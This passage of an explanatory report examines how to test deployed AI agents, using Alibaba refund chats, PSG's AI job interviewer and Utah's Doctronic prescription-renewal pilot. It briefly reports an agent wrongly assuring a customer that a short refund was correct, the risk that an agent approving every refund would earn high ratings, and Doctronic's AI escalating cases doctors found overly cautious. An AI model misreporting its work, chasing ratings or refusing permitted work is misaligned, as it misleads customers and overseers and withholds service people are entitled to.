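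The other two strategies are less useful for chats. A while-on-treatment analysis counts only what happened before the transfer, so it would miss the damage the agent was about to do. A hypothetical analysis estimates what the agent's error rate would have been without any rescue. Without further assumptions, the data only narrow this to between 7%, if the agent had handled all 40 emergencies correctly, and 11%, if it had handled none correctly.

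The width of that range is the share of chats that become emergencies. If that share is 4%, the choice of strategy matters little. If the company also transfers every customer who sounds annoyed, the share may approach Alibaba's 65%, and the result will depend mostly on how the company counts the transfers. It should choose the strategy before the test, when it can't yet see which one makes the agent look best.

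### Randomizing by worker, customer or chat

Alibaba randomized workers. A test that randomized individual chats would probably have missed the spillover, because each worker would have had some eligible chats with the agent's help and some without. Any attention the agent freed up would have benefited both kinds, as well as the worker's other chats, so comparing the two kinds would not have shown that gain.

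Statisticians call this spillover between cases "interference." *Operational Dosage* (2024) examines how limited staff capacity causes it in trials of services. The effect can also be harmful. If an agent sends a worker several angry customers at once, the worker's other customers have to wait.

Randomizing workers doesn't capture every spillover. The 302 treated workers were less than 1% of Taobao's workforce, so a dissatisfied customer who came back would almost always have reached someone outside the treatment group. After a full rollout, the same customer might get the agent again, and the test could not measure whether a second failure does more harm than the first.

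Randomizing customers instead deals with that problem. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, reports a test on nearly one million customers of an online shopping platform. One group received AI-generated offers of a partial refund and could keep the goods, while the others had to return the goods for a full refund. The platform paid out more in refunds, but it saved on processing and the customers who got the offers bought more afterwards, so the policy was profitable overall. Those customers also showed signs of strategic behaviour. Assigning each refund request separately would have made the later purchases and the strategic behaviour harder to measure, because many customers would have experienced both policies.

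The drawback of randomizing workers is lower precision. Some workers get better ratings than others, so 100 chats with one worker contain less information than 100 chats with 100 different workers. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, as

DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases per worker and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike one worker's cases are. Dividing the number of cases by DE gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.2. Wang and colleagues don't report one for chats.

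Suppose a shop assigns 20 staff to supervise a refund agent, with 100 requests each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 2,000 requests provide only as much information as about 336 independent ones. If the error rate is 8%, the margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.2. Doubling the requests per person raises the effective sample from 336 to only 365, while doubling the staff raises it to 672. A shop with 10 employees can't make up for having so few by running the test longer.

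The loss at Alibaba was probably smaller than the formula gives, because comparing workers with their own earlier results removes the stable differences between them. A shop with good records from before the test could make the same comparison.

When an agent works alone, no worker affects the result, so the shop can measure the agent's error rate by randomizing customers instead of workers. Most customers make only one or two requests, so the design effect is close to 1. If the shop also wants to measure the spillover onto staff, it can first randomly select the staff who will share their queue with the agent, then randomly select customers within those queues. Comparing the remaining work of these staff with the work of the other staff shows whether the agent helps or distracts them.

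### What ratings and repeat contacts can hide

Customers rated only 17% of all chats. If the customers who gave no rating after chatting with the agent were as satisfied as they would have been with a person, the average loss in satisfaction would be about 0.07 points instead of 0.41. If they were more annoyed than the customers who gave a rating, the loss would exceed 0.41 points. Wang and colleagues found similar response rates in the treatment and control groups, but eligible chats were such a small part of the total that a change in who rated them would hardly have affected those rates.

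Response rates seem to have depended on how the chat went. In the matched data, which combine the agent's and humans' chats, customers rated 23% of chats in the emotional alarm comparison and 16% in the comparison without escalations. If annoyed customers rate more often, a small increase in their number can look like a large fall in satisfaction.

Ratings also depend on how a result is delivered, not just on the result itself. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier Taobao experiment with an AI assistant that drafted messages for workers to edit, send or ignore. Ratings rose, but customers were no less likely to come back about the same issue within three days. At a refund desk, a customer who receives money by mistake is likely to be delighted, so an agent that approved every request could get excellent ratings.

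Repeat contacts don't depend on a customer's willingness to fill in a form, and they are closer to what the company wants to know. But customers who give up after a wrong refusal, or dispute the charge with their bank instead, count as successes because they never come back. A customer who only wants to check on a refund already on its way may count as a failure. Across all chats in the study, 43% led to a repeat contact within seven days, which seems too high for all of them to be mistakes by whoever answered.

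The choice of comparison affects these measures too. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot answering questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%, with no rise in returns or fall in ratings. Customers in the control group had no live help before buying, so the result shows that the chatbot was better than no help but doesn't show whether it was as good as a person.

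Ratings and repeat contacts don't show whether the agent's answer was correct. Wang and colleagues reproduce a chat in which a customer had paid 653 yuan but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. When the customer persisted, a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid it back. A less persistent customer might have accepted the agent's answer and left without giving a rating, and the chat would have counted as resolved. To count such errors, people need to check a random sample of chats against the order records, ideally without knowing whether the agent or a worker handled each chat.

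## AI interviewers for 70,000 job applicants

Alibaba's workers could take over a chat from the agent at any point. A company can also limit an agent in advance by giving it one step of a process and leaving the important decision to people. PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call centre staff for large companies, did this in the Philippines between March and June 2025, when its AI voice agent interviewed applicants for customer service jobs by phone. Nobody approved the agent's questions, but human recruiters decided who got a job offer.

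Jabarian and Henkel, who analysed the experiment, count 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. A computer randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to the AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two. PSG set these proportions. Because the human group was about a third the size of the AI group, the margin of error when comparing them is about 15% wider than it would have been with an equal split.

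Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as commuting distance, work history and expected pay. Both could ask follow-up questions. The agent disclosed at the start that it was an AI and that a person would review the interview. Applicants who completed the interview took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores to decide whether to make an offer.

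### Offers, job starts and retention

Before the experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*) listed the outcomes they would compare: whether the applicant completed the interview, received an offer, accepted it, started the job and stayed; the recruiter's score and comments; and the time each stage took.

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
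|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% (1,179) | 9.73% (3,904) | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% (763) | 6.62% (2,653) | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% (626) | 5.42% (2,172) | +17% |

Each difference is about 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in offers is roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points, allowing for similarity among decisions by the same recruiter.

The figures for job starts and retention are evidence that offers didn't rise simply because recruiters lowered their standards for applicants the AI had interviewed. They also avoid the selective labels problem, because they count successful hires among everyone assigned, including people who never got an offer. In both groups, 82% of those who started were still employed a month later, so the rise in retention comes from more people starting and isn't evidence that the hires the AI interviewed stayed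 longer.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that, among people who accepted an offer and started work, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to stay for a month. In the paper, that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. The difference could also be due to chance once the analysis makes the same allowance for recruiters.

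In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian says the gain in retention lasted up to four months. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also find no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Productivity was not on the original list of outcomes, and a firm can measure it only for people it hires, so the groups being compared are no longer fully random. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

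The researchers attribute the gains mainly to consistency. The AI covered ten or more topics in 50% of its interviews, compared with 25% for human recruiters. However, this comparison uses transcripts, which exist for about 68% of the AI group and only 14% of the human group. Availability may also have helped, since the agent could call at any hour and PSG competes with other recruiters for the same applicants. If the AI reached more people before they took another job, PSG could get some of the same benefit by scheduling human interviews faster. Completion rates would help separate the two explanations, but in the 2025 paper the researchers replaced that outcome with a classification of the transcripts.

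### How far human decisions protected applicants

An AI interviewer can keep someone from getting a job even if it doesn't make the hiring decision. The agent had technical problems in 7% of the AI interviews with transcripts, or about 1,900 people. In another 5%, the applicant refused to continue with an AI. Jabarian and Henkel assume in their cost estimates that a person redoes every failed interview, but they don't say whether PSG did this.

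About 165 of the 1,900 applicants would have received offers at the human group's average rate. The AI group as a whole still received about 400 more offers than it would have at that rate, but this gain went to other applicants and did not help anyone whose call crashed.

Interviewers could also end an interview when the applicant failed a basic requirement, for instance by living too far away. Human recruiters did this in about 25% of the interviews with transcripts and the AI in about 7%. Ending the interview amounted to a rejection, because applicants had to complete it and then take the test before a recruiter considered them for an offer. The AI therefore turned some applicants away before the human decision, but it passed more people on to that decision than human interviewers did, which may explain some of the extra offers.

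Recruiters could discount a garbled answer from applicants who got further, but they had little chance to ask the question again. Jabarian confirms in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025) that people the AI interviewed did not speak to a human before the decision. A firm could protect applicants better by automatically offering a human interview when the AI interview breaks down, and by letting reviewers call applicants back when information is missing. It should still count these applicants in the AI group and record how many needed a second conversation.

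Applicants' ratings would not have revealed most of this harm, because applicants can't know that a question the AI skipped would have led to an offer. Their average rating for how likely they were to recommend the firm was 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, a difference that could be chance. They found the AI less natural to talk to. About 3% of those interviewed by the AI felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person, though the second figure rests on only about 20 people. Only 14% of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it.

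### Recruiters as part of the system

Recruiters knew when an AI had conducted the interview, and they relied less on the interview score when it had. Among people who applied in person, a one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score was associated with a 9.1-point higher chance of an offer after an interview by a recruiter, but only 4.4 points after one by the AI. The same rise in the English test score was associated with a 10.8-point higher chance after a recruiter's interview and 13.6 points after an AI interview. Recruiters who said interviews mattered more to them than tests shifted furthest away from the interview score.

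The experiment therefore measures the AI interviewer together with the recruiters who review its interviews. Suppose the AI interviews 20 of 100 suitable applicants so poorly that their transcripts alone would get them rejected. Recruiters listen to the recordings, check the test scores and make offers to 15 of the 20 anyway. The firm loses 5 good hires and concludes that the AI is nearly harmless. If it then replaces the recruiters with software that scores transcripts, it could lose all 20.

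A shop could copy PSG's design by letting an agent question customers and collect photographs on its own while staff decide whether to pay the refund. Staff could then stop wrong payments, and the shop could see whether they make good decisions with the information the agent collects. The shop would still need a holdout to measure θ(s), the agent's error rate when it also decides on the refund.

PSG's two groups differ both in who asked the questions and in whether the reviewer had spoken to the applicant, a complication that a refund desk could avoid. Recruiters had conducted every human interview they reviewed, but they had not been on the call for the AI interviews. PSG could have separated the two effects by having a second recruiter review a random share of the human interviews.

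Hiding the type of interview from reviewers would help too, although the agent's introduction and voice reveal it on a recording. In the hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), the people who conducted the final interview did not know which group an applicant came from, so their judgement is a fairer measure of the earlier step. But a firm that plans to tell its recruiters which type of interview an applicant had also needs to know how they respond to that information.

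Leaving the hiring decision with people also used up the time the agent saved. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from applying to the first interview attempt was 0.3 days with the AI and 0.5 days with a human. But the wait from that attempt to an offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 with a human. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19, so a firm that automates interviews needs enough people to make the decisions that follow.

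### What the recruiters had expected

PSG surveyed 173 of its recruiters after the experiment and asked them to predict the results.

| Prediction for applicants the AI interviewed | Lower | Same | Higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer rate | 36% | 49% | 15% | Higher |
| Retention | 48% | 39% | 13% | Higher |

A further 61% expected the AI's interviews to be lower in quality. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that none of the recruiters believed the AI could do as well as they did. In the survey, however, nearly two-thirds expected offer rates to be equal or higher, though only about one recruiter in seven predicted the direction of either result.

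Recruiters were poorly placed to see the difference. At the average rates, a recruiter who reviewed 100 interviews of each kind would have made about 10 offers after the AI interviews and 9 after the human ones. A difference that small is hard to notice in daily work, and a crashed call is more memorable. Recruiters also had a stake in the answer, because the AI was doing part of their job. Staff are sometimes right, as the South African lender's managers were when they suspected that their branches rejected too many people. But neither firm could have known without a test whether its staff were right.

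Forecasts are more useful if a company collects them as numbers before the test and asks what result would change its plans. Early forecasts also make it harder for managers to claim afterwards that they had expected the result. PSG's survey came after the experiment, and 98 of the 173 recruiters had reviewed applicants in it, so the survey doesn't show what they would have predicted beforehand.

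### Why volunteers can't replace random assignment

When PSG offered applicants a choice of interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI (82% of remote applicants and 69% of those who came in person). This doesn't necessarily mean they liked talking to an AI. The invitation said they could schedule an AI interview at their convenience but would have to fit in with a human recruiter's availability. If applicants didn't answer in time, the AI called them to explain how it worked and ask for their choice.

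People who choose an AI differ from people who choose a human. Comparing customers who opt in to a company's agent with everyone else is therefore less reliable than assigning customers at random, though it is simpler. At PSG, applicants who chose the AI averaged 3.14 out of 6 on the English test and 47.5 out of 100 on the reasoning test, while those who chose a human averaged 3.37 and 49.8. Applicants took these tests after the interview, and many never reached them, so the interview may account for part of the gap.

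Even a modest difference of this kind can reverse a result. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are strong and 600 are weaker, and an AI interview raises everyone's chance of an offer by 5 percentage points. Given a choice, 60% of the strong applicants and 90% of the weaker ones pick the AI, or 78% overall.

| | Chose the AI | Offers | Chose a human | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 240 | 60 (25%) | 160 | 32 (20%) |
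| Weaker applicants | 540 | 54 (10%) | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| All | 780 | 114 (14.6%) | 220 | 35 (15.9%) |

The AI appears to reduce offers by 1.3 points, although it helps every applicant. Random assignment would give both interviewers the same mix of applicants, with offer rates of 16% for the AI and 11% for the human. The firm could also correct the comparison by comparing the interviewers separately for strong and weaker applicants, but only if it had recorded before the interview which applicants were strong. It can't do this for traits missing from its records, such as confidence or honesty, that affect both the choice of interviewer and the chance of an offer.

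The bias can also make an agent look better than it is. Customers with simple refund requests may choose the agent, while those with complicated ones wait for a person. The agent's error rate would then be lower among volunteers than in the stratum as a whole. It could instead be higher among volunteers if dishonest customers expect a machine to be easier to fool. The shop wouldn't know which effect was larger.

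An applicant's choice of interviewer can also influence the recruiters who judge the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used the experiment to model what happens when firms treat that choice as information about ability. In their model, if applicants don't know that firms do this, the less able ones end up worse off than under random assignment. At PSG, recruiters could see whether in-person applicants had chosen the AI, but couldn't see this for remote applicants.

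PSG avoided the problem of self-selection by randomly deciding which applicants could choose their interviewer. About 9.2% of the choice group received an offer, counting everyone in it regardless of which interviewer they picked, and PSG can fairly compare that figure with the rates in the other two groups. The comparison shows the effect of offering a choice, which a company needs to know if it plans to let customers choose permanently. If it plans to use the agent for everyone, it needs to compare the two groups without a choice. A company that asks for volunteers can still randomly decide which of them get the agent, but the result then applies only to people who would volunteer.

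## Utah's staged withdrawal of doctors' review from AI prescription renewals

Utah has agreed to let an AI take over a decision from doctors in stages, whereas PSG left job offers to its recruiters. Since January 2026, residents who take medicine for a chronic condition have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew their prescription. Under the plan, doctors first approve every renewal, then check renewals only after the fact, and eventually check only a small sample. The pilot shows what an organisation can learn by removing human approval in steps, although it is not a holdout because nobody assigns patients at random.

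### Three phases of review

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a prescription renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, suspends enforcement of that rule against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company follows a set protocol. Doctronic's AI may renew only 192 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. It can't change the dose. The list includes drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances.

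Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with data from Surescripts, which holds records of filled prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal; otherwise it escalates the case to a doctor. Patients must consent to the process and can ask for a doctor at any point.

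| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the pharmacy gets the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals a month | Afterwards |

In phase one, doctors must approve the AI's renewals before they take effect. The AI works unsupervised in phases two and three, but every case is audited in phase two and a sample is audited in phase three. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds.

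### How far the pilot has got

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the latest progress report on the pilot, found that it was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. The 12-month agreement ended in October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that any continuation needs a new decision, but it doesn't say whether the state has made one or mention a move to phase two. The public evidence suggests that a doctor has approved every renewal so far.

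In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class. The signed agreement instead sets the number at 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary published in March, gives the same figure. The state has since said that it changed the rule, without giving a date. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the state's approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, phase one needs at least 2,250 prescriptions.

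Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase. The changes the state lists don't affect this requirement. The 10% sample most likely belongs to phase three.

### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only when the system was already live. They argued that each renewal is a medical decision requiring a clinician to adjust the dose and check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this assessment, they warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They wanted people with medical training to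 review every such proposal before launch. They accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients, but also offered to help find safe uses of AI in medicine.

The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division gave their main reason: a doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the final agreement included many of these reviewers' suggestions. They also pointed to the limits on what the AI may renew, its medical questions, the escalation of complex cases and the requirement that patients see a doctor at regular intervals. They denied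 that the state had any financial interest in the outcome, and objected that the board's members had acted outside a public meeting. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and future proposals, and noted that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

This is a good defence of phase one, but it relies on the doctors. It gives no reason to think the AI could renew prescriptions safely without them, and the board's medical objections apply mainly to the later phases.

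The board compared the AI with careful practice rather than usual practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may also give emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. A fair test would compare the AI with doctors as they actually work. The memorandum concedes, however, that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

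The two sides have since formed a joint working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

### A second opinion on the disagreements only

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, but the state has started an independent check. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. After a second doctor reviewed that 9%, at least one doctor had agreed with the AI in 97% of all recommended renewals.

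Neither article gives the number of cases, so the table applies the percentages to 1,000.

| AI's decision | First doctor agreed | First doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 found it overly cautious |

The second doctor sided with the AI in about 43 of the 65 disputed renewals, which raised agreement from 655 to 698 out of 720. The second review could not have lowered agreement, because the second doctor never saw the 655 renewals that the first had approved.

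The effect may be large. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor questioned 9, and the second agreed with 3 of those objections. If the second doctor would also question 9 out of 100, and would have judged the first doctor's 9 the same way without knowing about the objections, the second would question 6 of the 91 renewals that the first approved. Both doctors would then approve only 85. The AI's score would be 97% if one approval is enough, 91% with a single doctor and 85% if both must approve.

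Doctronic could replace this guess with a measurement by sending a random tenth of the approved renewals to a second doctor as well. The second doctor shouldn't know which renewals the first had questioned. Each approved renewal in the sample would count as ten, as in Manapat's fraud estimates.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is plausible. On the assumptions above, two doctors would agree on 88 of the 100 renewals, both approving 85 and both questioning 3. The reported agreement is encouraging for the AI, but it also means that one doctor's objection is weak evidence of an error.

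The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), patients whose cases the AI escalated got an appointment for a video or phone consultation with a person. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. This would avoid some escalations like the 87 needless ones, but the system would probably also approve some renewals like the 193 it rightly escalated, since the AI was uncertain about both groups. The first results would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

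Doctronic also has a financial reason to make this change. It charges $4 for a renewal, according to Medical Economics, and can send patients the AI turns down to a free video visit, so it presumably pays for a doctor's time with each escalation. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns more generally that once a system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received.

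### What 250 cases without a serious error can show

A doctor's request for a laboratory result is a minor disagreement. The rate of serious AI errors, such as renewing a drug that has become dangerous for the patient, matters more for phase two. Even if doctors find no such errors in phase one, the true rate could be above zero, because rare errors can easily be absent from a small sample.

If each of *n* randomly drawn cases has a probability *e* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *e* at which this chance falls to 5%:

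(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

| Cases, none with a serious error | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no use | 95% |
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
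| 250 | 1.2% | 1.19% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

If doctors find one serious error in 250 cases, the exact limit rises from 1.2% to 1.9%, and with two it is 2.5%.

Whether 0.24% is low enough depends on how many people will use the system. At 100,000 renewals a year, a 0.24% rate would allow up to 240 serious errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250 cases and a 29% chance of not appearing in 1,250.

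The limit also assumes that doctors catch every serious error. If they catch only a share *q* of them, the limit becomes roughly 3/(*nq*), so if they catch half, finding none in 250 cases rules out only serious error rates above 2.4%. Combining the phases to get 1,250 cases requires the AI to stay the same throughout.

Utah chose the same first stage of 250 requests for Legion Health, another company whose AI renews prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's comparison of the two pilots. The number therefore looks more like a convention than a calculation of how many cases each set of drugs requires.

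### First comers and 192 drugs

Even the 1.2% limit is too optimistic for Doctronic, because the rule of three requires a random sample of the cases the system will later handle, and the first 250 patients are just the ones who came first. They may be younger than later users, more comfortable with apps and more likely to take a single common medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among users.

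Waiting for more early users doesn't solve this problem. If the AI made no errors in 2,500 of their cases, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.12%, but only for early users. A holdout among applicants would also cover only the people who apply while it is running. But a continuous holdout would include new kinds of patients as they start using the service, whereas counting toward a 250-case threshold ends once the AI has passed it.

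The number of drugs is a bigger problem. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, each drug would have about 1.3 patients, and a single case without an error is consistent with an error rate as high as 95%. After all 1,250 patients, each drug would have six or seven, and the upper limit would still be 35% to 39% if none of them had an error. In practice, patients will cluster on the most common drugs, and some drugs may have no patients. To get a limit of 1.2% for every drug, the state would need 250 patients for each, or 48,000 in total.

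The new rule of 250 prescriptions per group helps, but a group's overall results can still obscure differences between its drugs. The blood-thinning group contains aspirin, apixaban, clopidogrel, rivaroxaban and ticagrelor. If 240 of its 250 renewals were for aspirin, the group would advance with very little evidence about the other four.

The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI misses a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. In the extreme case, 125 patients have two prescriptions each, and the AI gets either both right or both wrong. Then 250 renewals without an error provide only as much evidence as 125 independent cases, and the upper limit on the error rate is 2.4%.

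The state has already begun to treat some drugs differently. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and the state has since dropped both flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, up-to-date laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor. It also argues that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with asking for up-to-date results. Drugs that can do serious harm could form their own stratum and stay in phase one longer, while allergy tablets move ahead.

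### Agreement with a doctor and the patient's health

Doctors' agreement with the AI is easy to measure, but it doesn't always match whether a renewal is safe for the patient. Suppose someone's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription. The AI has the pharmacy records, but neither it nor the reviewing doctor has the latest blood test. Both approve the renewal, the pilot counts an agreement, and the drug harms the patient. In another case, the doctor asks for a blood test that turns out normal. The pilot counts a disagreement, although the renewal would have been safe.

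The reviewing doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Like the recruiters who reviewed AI interviews at PSG, they couldn't easily tell whether the AI had failed to ask something important. Doctronic could test for this by having a doctor call a random sample of patients and take a fresh medical history without seeing the AI's notes.

Health outcomes would be better evidence, but they take longer to measure and have many causes. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor to moderate at most. The state had left most outcome measures for later phases. The absence of reports is weak evidence about the AI, because a patient who has a bad reaction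 may not connect it with the renewal, and because a doctor also approved every prescription in phase one.

An escalation can also harm a patient who never attends the appointment and runs out of medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking medicines as prescribed. To find out whether the AI prevents more harm than it causes, the state would need to compare patients who use the AI with similar people who renew their prescriptions in the usual way, but the pilot has no such comparison group.

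### Nolla's narrower acne pilot

Another company, Nolla Health, announced on 5 October 2026 that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the limits are tighter because issuing a first prescription carries more clinical responsibility than renewing a doctor's prescription.

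| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renew an existing prescription | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Drugs | 192 at signing | Low-risk treatments for the skin only |
| Review before issue | One doctor | Two independent doctors |
| Pass mark for the next stage | None in the signed agreement | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Final sampling | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

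A hard stop is a rule that blocks or escalates a case whatever the AI recommends. Nolla's hard stops cover minors, pregnancy and severe acne, among other things. After a severe adverse event, doctors also go back to reviewing every case.

Nolla's AI makes the harder decision, but its pilot should be easier to learn from because it covers one condition and a short list of treatments. A few hundred patients therefore provide much more evidence about each treatment than Doctronic's pilot does. An unsuitable cream is also likely to do less harm than an unsuitable blood thinner.

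The 95% pass mark is clearer than anything in Doctronic's agreement, but whether a system meets it depends on how the company combines the two doctors' opinions. Doctronic's first results would fail under one method, at 91%, and pass under another, at 97%. A system that doctors agree with 93% of the time in the long run would also reach 95% by chance about one time in ten, given 250 cases and one opinion per case.

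The requirement of no missed hard stops targets serious errors more directly, but only ineligible patients test it. Suppose 300 patients use the service and 20 of them are pregnant, under 18 or otherwise ineligible. If the system stops all 20, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 14%, compared with 1% if all 300 had been ineligible and stopped. Nolla could safely tighten this estimate by running invented ineligible patients through the system.

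### Auditing everyone or exposing a few

The audits in Doctronic's second and third phases leave every patient exposed to the AI's errors, while a holdout would expose only a few. For example, if the AI approved 10,000 renewals a month and 50 of them contained a serious error, the audits would leave patients exposed to all 50.

| | Random audit of 10% | Holdout of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals issued without prior approval | 10,000 | 1,000 |
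| Serious errors among them | 50 | about 5 |
| Doctors' reviews beforehand | 0 | 9,000 |
| Doctors' reviews afterwards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious errors in the reviewed sample | about 5 | about 5 |

Both samples measure the AI's error rate equally well. The audit needs a tenth as many reviews but exposes ten times as many patients to renewals that no doctor has checked in advance. It therefore makes sense to use a holdout while the error rate is unknown, and to switch to audits once the rate is low enough that reviewing renewals in advance is no longer worth the doctors' time.

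Phase two of Utah's plan limits risk by capping enrollment at 1,000 patients and reviewing every decision. If the state instead enrolled 2,000 patients and randomly sent half of the renewals to a doctor first, it would still get 1,000 cases without prior review. It could also compare the two groups' health over the same months, which the current plan doesn't allow, but phase two would take twice as long.

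Phase three relies on the audit to detect whether the AI gets worse, but if five serious errors occur, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all of them. If the service handles only 200 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 10 files, and finding no errors in them rules out only error rates above 26%. Monthly reviews may also come after a patient has finished a 30-day supply.

These calculations hold only if the sample is random. The agreement requires only a "structured sampling approach", although the state's letter to the board promised random sampling. If Doctronic could choose which renewals its doctors review, it could leave out the problematic ones. The state could prevent this by drawing the sample itself.

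## What customers in such a test are owed

Doctronic's patients had to agree before the AI considered their renewal, whereas the South African loan applicants never learned that a computer had selected them at random. Under European Union law, whether a company must ask customers first depends on the decision. The law treats an online shop's agent refusing a €15 refund differently from a lender's agent refusing a loan, even when nobody checks either refusal before it takes effect.

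### Decisions made solely by machine

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice read this right as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if the customer never objects.

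There are three exceptions. A company may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person reach a human, state their case and contest the decision.

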